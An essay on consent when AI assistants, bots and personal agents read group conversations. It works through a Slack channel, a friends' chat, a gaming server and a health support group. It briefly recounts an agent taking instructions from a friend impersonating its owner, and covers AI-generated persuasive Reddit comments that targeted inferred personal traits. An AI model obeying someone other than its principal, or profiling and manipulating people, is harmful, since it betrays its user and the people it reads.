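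The case is weak evidence that people object to AI systems reading a forum. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), a moderator said the moderation team was happy to give data to researchers, especially those who asked first. The team objected that these researchers hadn't asked and had manipulated members "rather than simply observing data". The moderators cited OpenAI as a better example because it had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum without experimenting on anybody.

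One of the moderators' complaints does concern reading. The researchers had used a language model to infer people's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their past posts, which the moderators said targeted people "in personal ways that they did not sign up for". The researchers used these inferences to make their comments more persuasive, so we can't tell from the complaint whether the moderators would have minded the inferences alone. But a silent assistant can make the same inferences, and the moderators' willingness to share data can't establish that each member accepts that.

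Moderators can speak more credibly for the forum as a whole. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the released comments, points out that research ethics usually focuses on individual consent, whereas AI in an online community may also break shared norms and harm the group. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, quoted in Retraction Watch, asked whether people on r/changemyview would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. Even if everyone who received an AI's comment had agreed to it, the other members could have lost that trust. An ambient AI may likewise make a whole group more guarded, including people whose messages it never saves.

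A group therefore needs a say of its own, in addition to its members' individual choices. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes a study that sought agreement from both. The researchers wanted to test a chatbot on Reddit users who had posted toxic comments, and first approached the moderators of 58 forums. Four moderators were interested and sought their teams' consent, and seven forums took part. The researchers then recruited 893 people individually. Asking first ruled out most of the forums, but the researchers could still run the study.

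### When an employer's permission is enough

Employers have a stronger claim than moderators to decide for others, because they already decide much of what happens at work, including working hours. *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* describes a trial that assigned 117 American surgical training programmes to either standard or more flexible limits on working hours. The programme directors agreed to take part, but nobody asked the individual trainees. All trainees in a programme had to work to the same schedule, and the researchers considered the risk minimal.

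An assistant's work on customer records is similar. If the manager asked Ines whether the buyer was leaving, she would have to answer, so the company may let software collect the same news. Her manager may need to know that she is away on Thursday, but has no similar right to know that she will be at a hospital. An employer can consent on employees' behalf to the collection of work information they would have to hand over anyway, but not to a file about the employees themselves.

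In the EU, an employer can't consent for its staff. Regulators doubt that employees can refuse freely, so the employer usually needs a legal ground other than consent to have an AI system read their conversations.

Staff representatives can help where individuals don't dare to refuse. *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials* (Gallo, Weijer and colleagues, 2012) lists a workplace trial whose researchers consulted an employee advisory board. It also lists a trial in fire stations where chiefs or union representatives gave permission and the researchers reported individual consent as well. In Ines's company, representatives could insist that managers not ask the assistant about named colleagues, which Ruth would find hard to demand alone.

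### One member's own agent

Ruth's refusal would achieve little if Tom could connect the channel to his own agent. The usual argument for letting him is that a message belongs to the person who receives it. Information Age, a magazine of the Australian Computer Society, asked several experts about AI features in email. James Patto, a Melbourne lawyer, regarded them as tools a mailbox owner chooses to manage their own inbox, and compared them to spam filters, which nobody expects senders to consent to. Dana McKay of RMIT University thought senders "should have to consent" before a recipient's AI reads their private emails.

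Patto's argument covers a lot of ordinary use. Ines chose to write to Tom, and he may reread her message, print it or search for it a year later without asking her. If he needed ten people's permission to have an AI summarize a thread he missed, he would either ignore the rule or fall behind on his work.

But receiving a message doesn't entitle Tom to do everything with it. Someone who receives a letter may keep it, but under copyright law the writer generally keeps the right to publish it. Patto himself says that consent matters much more when a company uses emails for something materially different, such as training models. A single member of a chat can cause that kind of use. According to Information Age, a Meta spokesperson said the company doesn't train its AI on private messages with friends and family, but may use messages that someone in the chat has shared with the AI.

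Although Ines told Tom about the appointment, she still has an interest in whether a company keeps her words, whether software combines them with other remarks, and who hears them next. Tom can't waive those interests for her. Otter's terms require the account holder to get the other participants' permission, but Social Europe's *AI Note-Takers at Work* argues that leaving this to one person would probably not produce valid consent under the GDPR.

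A member may reasonably use an AI on messages they have received, for example to catch up on a thread, if the results go only to them, the vendor doesn't train on the messages, and the AI doesn't build profiles of the other people. An agent that keeps one memory across several groups, like the one Borges added to his friends' chats, doesn't meet these conditions, so its owner should ask everyone first. A member may use the Messages plugin to search old texts for a restaurant, but not to gather everything a friend has ever said about her marriage.

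Nobody else in the group can check whether Tom follows this rule, since the agent runs on his device. A written rule still helps, because many people connect an agent without thinking of the others, and a line in the channel's description would remind them.

### A member who needs the AI

Suppose Marek, another member of the sales team, returns to work after a stroke and has trouble finding names. An AI system listens to his meetings and shows him a name when he hesitates. Ruth shouldn't be able to forbid it, any more than she could forbid a blind colleague's reading software. In many countries, the employer must also make reasonable adjustments for Marek.

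Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, tested software of this kind on written dialogues, though not with disabled people in mind. At each pause, the software decides whether to offer a hint of one to three words, and only about 12% of the pauses needed one. It uses the recent conversation and a stored profile of the person it helps. Without the profile, the share of hints that exactly matched the expected one fell by 24.7 percentage points. If the team required Marek's aid to remember nothing, it might well work much worse.

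The profile in those tests, however, described the user. Marek's aid may need Ruth's name and which customers she looks after, but not information about her son's troubles. The team shouldn't vote on whether Marek may use the aid, but it can fairly ask that nobody else can query the aid's notes and that the vendor doesn't train on them. Under these conditions, someone who exaggerated their need would gain little.

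The others should know that such aids may be reading or listening, but an announcement that names Marek could reveal something about his health. A general sentence in the channel's notice avoids this: "Some of us use AI aids to read, hear or remember what people say here."

### Whether one person can be left out

Letting everybody decide for their own messages seems the fairest of the five rules, since the ten could use the assistant while Ruth stayed out of it. That depends on whether the assistant can ignore her messages.

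Suppose Ruth writes that she can't work on Friday because her son Daniel has a court hearing, and the system discards her message. Tom replies, "Of course. I hope the hearing goes well for Daniel." Tom has agreed to let the system read his messages, so it now has a record of the hearing and Daniel's name. The system could discard every reply to Ruth, but then it would lose much of what Tom was happy to share, and it might still detect that he took all her Friday calls. Missing messages can also cause errors. If the system has Tom's "fine, take off ten percent" but not Ruth's question, it may record a discount for the wrong customer.

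On Claude Tag's more expensive business plan, an administrator can restrict who may use Claude by role, a setting an installer could easily mistake for a way to leave people out. Claude refuses a restricted member's requests and never replies to their messages automatically. But according to Anthropic, when that member replies in a thread a permitted colleague started, Claude receives the reply, marked as coming from somebody who can't use it, and may read it as context. Ruth would lose access to the assistant while it could still read her replies in those threads, which is nearly the opposite of what she asked for.

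A system can more realistically leave a person out of its *records*. Gallo and colleagues mention a Canadian study of exercise in primary schools that worked this way. Teachers agreed to the exercise programme for their whole class, whatever the parents had decided, but the researchers collected no data on children whose parents had declined. An assistant could read the whole conversation, save nothing that Ruth wrote or that concerns her, and decline to answer questions about her. Its filters will sometimes miss a remark by or about her, so she should be able to see what it has saved.

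### What to do when somebody says no

The five rules work better together. Any member may propose an assistant, and the administrator may refuse it. The group decides whether it wants an AI reader, by a threshold fixed beforehand. Each person then decides what the system may save or conclude about them. If the system can't respect one person's refusal of a particular function, the group has to switch that function off for everybody or use the assistant somewhere else.

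Someone, preferably Tom, can ask Ruth privately what she objects to, as long as she is free not to answer. If she objects to the vendor keeping a copy, a product that stores nothing may satisfy her. If she doesn't want an AI to read her conversations with colleagues, the team can open a second channel for customer news and put the assistant there. The company can require her to post customer news in that channel, just as it could require her to fill in a form, and the original channel stays as it was.

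Telling Ruth that she is free to leave would not solve the problem, even if the group were not part of her job. *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (2026) compared 316 Reddit forums and found that forums were more likely to change their rules where members spoke up, while members' departures had hardly any connection with rule changes. The study is correlational, but it suggests that an administrator who waits for people to leave before reconsidering an assistant may learn nothing from their departures.

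The team must also make sure its refusal lasts. If a member removes Claude from a channel, another member can add it back. With Anthropic's setting for blocked channel names, Claude doesn't read or respond in a matching channel even if someone invites it, except in some very large Slack installations.

### Keeping the agreement up to date

A sound agreement can fail within a few months even if nobody breaks it. Five events are likely to cause this, and each failure has a sign that an ordinary member can notice.

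| Event | What the installer should do | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody joins | Tell them privately before they write, and save nothing of theirs until they answer | The newest member doesn't know that an AI reads the channel |
| The system can reach old messages | Set a start date and leave out everything earlier unless its authors agree | The assistant mentions something from before that date, or quotes somebody who has left |
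| Somebody deletes a message | Delete it from the memory store and the transcripts too | The assistant's answer relies on a message that nobody can find |
| Somebody withdraws | Stop saving their messages, delete what is there, and tell them what can't be undone | The assistant still answers questions about them |
| The system starts doing something new | Ask again, about the new function only | The assistant does something that the pinned notice doesn't mention |

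**Newcomers.** Margheim sent every new member a private message with the consent form, and put the word "researcher" in the displayed username as a reminder. An assistant's name should be equally plain. A newcomer also affects existing members, since someone who joins in June can ask the assistant about what was said in March. Claude handles this fairly carefully when the newcomer is a guest from outside the company. If an administrator has allowed limited use in channels with guests, Claude restarts running conversations with narrower access and posts a notice. Guests can still ask it what the channel's notes contain, so somebody should read the notes before inviting guests.

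Margheim told members that agreeing to the study did not make their earlier posts available as data. The same promise is hard to keep with an assistant that can read a channel's full history, as Claude can. Starting a new channel is safer than relying on the assistant to follow an instruction to ignore the history.

**Deleted messages.** The researchers who compared Reddit forums knew that people might delete posts after collection, so they published no posts or usernames, even though this may prevent others from fully reproducing their results. An assistant can't do the same, because repeating what people wrote is part of its job. If the vendor can't delete single messages, the installer can ask for a short retention period for everything. With Claude, even that may not help in a busy channel, because a company's retention period runs from a session's last activity.

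**Withdrawal.** IAPP's *Consent as legal basis for EU and U.K. employment* explains that under the GDPR, people must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. If Ruth's colleagues agreed by clicking a button, they shouldn't have to write to the legal department to change their minds. According to JD Supra's summary of an opinion by the Greek data protection authority, once somebody withdraws consent, the organisation also may not continue processing their data on a different legal ground. A company that intends to run the assistant whatever people answer should therefore give notice, explain its legal ground and handle objections honestly instead of asking for consent.

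A team that no longer wants Claude in its channel has to remove it and then have an administrator delete the memory and transcripts that remain. Anthropic advises removing Claude first because it may otherwise keep answering in the channel under the company's general settings. Neither step undoes the changes Claude has made to customer records or takes back what it has already told colleagues.

**New functions.** The moderators say the Zurich researchers had ethics approval for arguments based on people's values, then switched to personalised arguments without going back to the ethics commission. Recital 43 of the EU GDPR presumes that consent isn't free if people can't agree separately to different kinds of processing where separate consent would be appropriate. The Spanish regulator is stricter about AI that transcribes speech. Under its April 2026 guidance, consent applies to one recording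 session and expires when the session ends (Inside Privacy, *Spain's Supervisory Authority Issues New Guidance on AI‑Based Voice Transcription*).

A channel has no sessions in that sense, and asking every morning would teach people to click yes without reading. The team can instead name someone to read the vendor's release notes each month and ask again if the assistant gains a new source of messages, a new audience or a new use for what it has saved. The new function should stay off until everyone has answered. If the vendor has switched it on for all customers with no way to refuse, the team should remove the assistant from the channel.

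## Four cases worked through

The four cases below are invented, though each resembles a real product or group. No regulator, platform or professional body seems to have issued a standard that would settle them. The recommendations are judgements based on the studies, laws and products described so far. Someone who weighed the same evidence differently could disagree, especially about the gaming server.

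### A work channel with 35 members

A furniture wholesaler organises its deliveries in a Slack channel. Of the 35 members, 33 work in Ohio and two in Dublin, and any of the company's 400 employees can open the channel. The head of logistics wants to add an ambient assistant like Claude Tag, which would read every message and keep notes, so that nobody has to ask twice why a truck is late.

The channel is open to the whole company, so the assistant could use its notes in other channels. According to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*, nothing Claude learns in a channel is "attached to you individually". So Claude keeps no file under a driver's name, but a note about a late delivery can still name the driver, and the transcript shows who wrote what. Anyone in the channel can also open the full record of a task Claude has worked on, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*. The assistant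 is at least a logger, and it becomes much like a researcher once a manager asks it about a colleague.

The members probably regard the channel as a working record, since they write under their real names and know that the company keeps the history. Ohio requires only one participant's consent to an interception, so the wiretap laws are unlikely to stop the company from letting the assistant read their written messages. For the two people in Dublin, the company must have a legal ground, tell them about the assistant, and take their objections seriously. It would be simplest to treat all 35 members that way.

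Some teams have obtained unanimous consent, though it looks very unlikely in a group of 35. If each member is 90% likely to agree, the chance that all 35 do is 2.5%, and each would have to be about 98% likely for an even chance. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) describe a proactive agent that worked in more than 20 teams at their own company for five months. Every member signed an opt-in agreement before the agent joined their team. Anybody could add the tag #NoAgent to a message to stop the agent from reading it.

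This shows that an employer can ask people one by one. It can't show how often a single refusal kept the agent out, because a team with a member who wouldn't sign would never have received the agent. People who work for an AI developer are also probably more willing to sign than furniture dispatchers. The tag is a good idea, but a person in a hurry will forget it, and a colleague's untagged reply may repeat the protected information.

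The company should open a new, private channel for delivery news, put the assistant there, and leave the old channel without AI. In a private channel the notes don't spread to the rest of the company, and a new channel has no history to read. The company can require employees to post delivery news there. The members should vote first, with a threshold of perhaps two thirds set in advance. Anyone should then be able to opt out of the notes without giving a reason, and the assistant should save nothing about anyone who hasn't agreed to it.

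Managers should also promise not to ask the assistant about named colleagues. This promise would help the company too, because dispatchers who suspect that the assistant reports on them will probably hide their questions. *CHOIR* (2025) describes a similar problem with a chatbot that used lab documents to answer questions in four university research labs. Students worried about how others would judge them and preferred to ask in private, so the lab directors saw less of what their students didn't know.

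If the company later changes its mind, removing the assistant will not fully stop it. Anthropic warns that scheduled tasks in a channel keep running after somebody removes Claude, although they can no longer post there.

Using two channels won't fully separate work from private life, because people can mention both in the same sentence: "The Dayton truck is late, Carl's back has gone again." No filter will catch every such remark. A colleague who reads the notes once a week can delete the mention of Carl's back, but it will stay in the vendor's transcript. The company should tell people so, or choose a product that deletes its transcripts quickly. The arrangement still reduces what the assistant learns about people, and I think that is enough for a channel about furniture.

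If the company wanted to use the assistant's answers in appraisals, every employee would have to agree individually. Few could refuse freely, so the company shouldn't install the assistant in that case.

### Eight friends and one member's agent

Nadia and seven friends in Bristol have shared a WhatsApp group since university. She connects a personal agent to the group. The agent receives every message, sometimes answers in the chat, and saves what seems useful in a memory that it also uses in her work and family chats.

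Like a logger, the agent keeps a record. It also carries what it has read into other conversations and remembers things about each friend, so it needs the kind of consent a researcher would. The group is about as private as a chat can be, with eight people who know each other talking about their health, their money and one another. British data protection law probably exempts Nadia's private use, which leaves the decision almost entirely to the friends.

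A theory of communication used in *Remini* (2025), a study of a chatbot that helps people who are close to each other share memories, helps explain why Nadia can't decide alone. In this theory, everyone who receives private information in a group becomes a co-owner of it and has to negotiate with the others who else may have it. When Joe tells the group that he is leaving his wife, Nadia co-owns that news with the others.

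She should therefore keep the agent out until all seven have said yes. She should ask them privately, so that nobody has to refuse in front of the others, and ask about reading, saving and answering separately. According to *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, when Borges introduced Liv, he asked each member of one group by name whether they were comfortable, while in another group somebody had to ask who Liv was.

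If one friend refuses, the agent leaves. Nadia may still have it find an old address or summarize a long thread for her alone, within the limits that apply to any member. If all seven agree, each should be able to pause the agent. *Remini* suggests a "privacy mode" that temporarily suspends a chatbot's participation. In Nadia's group, pausing the agent has to stop it from reading messages as well as sending them.

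The friends should also decide how to handle the next agent. Three of the twelve people who answered Borges's questions built agents of their own after meeting Liv. Agreeing to Nadia's agent doesn't mean agreeing to Joe's, which would have a different memory and owner.

Nadia would need the same seven permissions if she quietly let an agent with the same memory read the chat on her laptop. Nobody would ask her to get them, because nobody would notice she was breaking the rule, so she could fairly complain that the rule punishes honesty. But friends rely on plenty of rules that nobody can enforce, such as not showing a message to the person it is about. She also has a selfish reason to be careful. One of Borges's friends pretended to be him to give Liv instructions, and Chen and colleagues list mistaking another person's words for the user's as a known problem with assistants.

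If the agent keeps nothing from the chat, Nadia could instead tell the others, give them a few days to object, and switch it on if nobody does.

### An open gaming server with 5,000 members

Anyone can join this Discord server through a public link. Members use pseudonyms and come from many countries, and a lot of them are teenagers. A moderation bot checks every message for slurs and fraudulent links and stores nothing. The owner wants to add a second bot that stores information about members so that newcomers can find out who everybody is.

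According to its listing on Top.gg, a directory of Discord bots, *Kodama* indexes messages as they arrive and has a command for understanding a member's "usual topics and vibe". The listing also includes ways to opt out and to have the bot forget things.

The owner can't count on Discord to check either bot. Discord's *Getting Started with Privileged Intent Review* explains that since 10 June 2026, a developer has to apply for access to message content only when more than 10,000 users can see the bot. Below that number, the developer can switch the access on without applying. A bot that serves only this server would never need a review, although a popular one on many servers would.

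The review form still contains good questions for the owner to ask the bot's maker. Modmail's *Intents Review Process* reproduces them: can users opt out, does the bot store messages outside Discord, does it keep them for more than 30 days, how do people ask for deletion, and does anyone train AI on the messages? Modmail, whose bot relays messages between members and moderators, also suggests answers for people who run its software, a reminder that a completed form contains what the developer has chosen to declare.

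The moderation bot resembles a member who was asked to keep order and who forgets each message immediately. The memory bot resembles a researcher, since it shows others its conclusions about individuals. Most members know the server is open, so they probably expect strangers to read what they write, but they may not expect anybody to summarize them.

European members have rights under the GDPR. Discord's *Developer Policy* (2024) also forbids developers from profiling users or their relationships, or obtaining data about children under 13, and it restricts the collection of health information. Only Discord can decide whether a description of a member's "usual topics and vibe" counts as profiling, but the owner should find out before installing anything that produces one.

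The owner should keep the moderation bot, with a plain notice in the welcome message, and turn down the bot that remembers members. Each member would have to opt in to the second bot, and a poll can't replace their individual agreement. If members opted in at the rate people volunteered in Hudson and Bruckman's chatrooms, about 26 of the 5,000 would.

A poll can approve a memory of the *server*, though. Top.gg's *Memory* describes a bot that reads only the channels somebody has turned on, and keeps decisions, deadlines and answers with their sources. The owner could turn it on in the channels for tournament results and playing guides, after a poll and a few weeks for objections. A member who objects can stay out of those channels and ask to have earlier posts removed.

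Many members would find this timid, and they have a good argument. Everything on the server is already searchable, the regulars know who is who, and funny descriptions of members would help newcomers settle in. But any stranger could use a single command to get a portrait of a fourteen-year-old, and the bot's maker could choose to include when she is usually online. According to Discord, even bots without access to message content receive the times of messages and the voice channels that members join. Being able to opt out will help her only if she knows that the portrait exists.

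The owner could accept a bot that remembers members if it saved only what they told it about themselves, such as their time zone and favourite character, because each member would then choose what it stored. Discord's *You Might Not Need a Privileged Intent* confirms that a bot receives direct messages and mentions without special access, so it wouldn't need to read any other messages.

### A closed support group with 60 members

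Aoife runs a WhatsApp group in Ireland for people with multiple sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system that often causes exhaustion. She approves every new member. On a busy day the group writes 150 messages, and she wants an AI to post a summary each evening.

To write the summary, the AI has to read everything and usually sends it to a company's servers. It then produces a new record that is shorter than the conversation and much easier to forward. That record can contain very sensitive information. If it mentions that a member has stopped taking a drug, leaving out her name won't hide her from 59 people who know her.

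Nearly every sign suggests a private conversation: members need approval to join, the group is small, and they are there to discuss an illness. Under the GDPR, health information generally requires explicit consent. A volunteer might argue that she is acting in her private life, but she shouldn't rely on that argument in a group of 60 people who mostly met through their disease.

Aoife can't consent for the others. Many of the 20 WhatsApp administrators in *Creating Group Rules with AI* felt they had no right to grant an AI access on their own, and almost all strongly opposed giving it sensitive content such as health information. One ran a support group for people with albinism. The sample is small and the AI's access was hypothetical, but the administrators had these concerns even though the AI would have reduced their work.

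Each member would have to opt in, and if each is 90% likely to agree, the chance that all 60 will is less than one in 500. Leaving out members who refuse wouldn't work either, because when one member reports a relapse, a dozen others reply, and their replies can reveal it.

Aoife should not have an AI summarize the support group. She could open a second group for practical matters, such as clinic telephone numbers and benefit forms, and say in the invitation that an AI will summarize it every evening. Joining that group would be real consent, because people who decline lose no support. In the main group, a volunteer could write a short digest by hand and leave out personal news.

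She also has to consider what members can do without her involvement. *What WhatsApp's "Advanced Chat Privacy" Really Does* explains that anyone in a chat can call on Meta AI or use a "Summarize" feature, which sends the chat's text through Meta's servers, though Meta says it can't view the messages. Turning on Advanced Chat Privacy restricts Meta's AI features in the group. According to EFF, an administrator can then stop other members from changing the setting.

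Before she turns it on, Aoife should ask privately whether anybody depends on those summaries. The strongest criticism of her decision is that refusing summaries protects members who are well enough to read 150 messages, while those too tired to do so fall behind and may stop reading altogether, although the group exists for them. A private summary that a member requests for herself partly answers this criticism, because nobody else receives it and the group gets no new record. The group shouldn't take that option away from someone who needs it, just as the sales team shouldn't take away Marek's aid. Some members may still get less help than an evening summary would give them.

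Aoife could say yes if each member's phone wrote the summary for that member alone and sent nothing to a server. One administrator in the Indian study, who ran a neighbourhood group, said he would worry less if all the processing happened on his device. Aoife would still need to tell the group first and leave time for objections.

### The results compared

| Case | Consent needed | Recommendation | Fact that would reverse it |
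|---|---|---|---|
| Work channel of 35 | A vote, then opt-out; opt-in for anything about a person | Install it in a new private channel for delivery news | The company wants to use its answers in appraisals |
| Eight friends | Opt-in by all seven others | Keep the agent out until everybody has agreed | The agent keeps nothing from the chat |
| Gaming server of 5,000 | Notice for the moderation bot; opt-in for the memory of members | Keep the first bot and turn down the second | The second bot saves only what members tell it about themselves |
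| Support group of 60 | Explicit opt-in by everyone | No automatic summaries of the support chat | Each phone writes its owner's summary and sends nothing out |

The cases differ most in what the system does with messages. The two bots on the gaming server have the same members and are subject to the same law, but they need different consent because one discards what it reads and the other describes people. All four facts that would reverse a recommendation concern what the system saves, where the messages go or how somebody uses the answers, rather than the group itself.

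The next factor was how private people considered the conversation to be. Gamers can approve a searchable record of their tournament channels by poll, but a record of the support group needs sixty individual agreements, even if the same software produces both. Whether permission could work in practice then depended on how refusals were handled. Nadia can remove her agent, the wholesaler can offer another channel, and a gamer can avoid a few channels, but no summary of the support group could leave out one member's relapse and still follow the conversation.

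Comparing the AI with a member, a logger or a researcher added little once the data flow was clear, though it makes the decision easier to explain to a group. The law did the least to distinguish the cases. It added duties for the wholesaler's two employees in Dublin, placed almost no limits on the friends, and gave the same answer as the other steps for the support group. The law would matter much more if the conversations were spoken. If the friends moved to a call and one of them were in California, Nadia's agent might legally need everybody's consent, even if it kept nothing.
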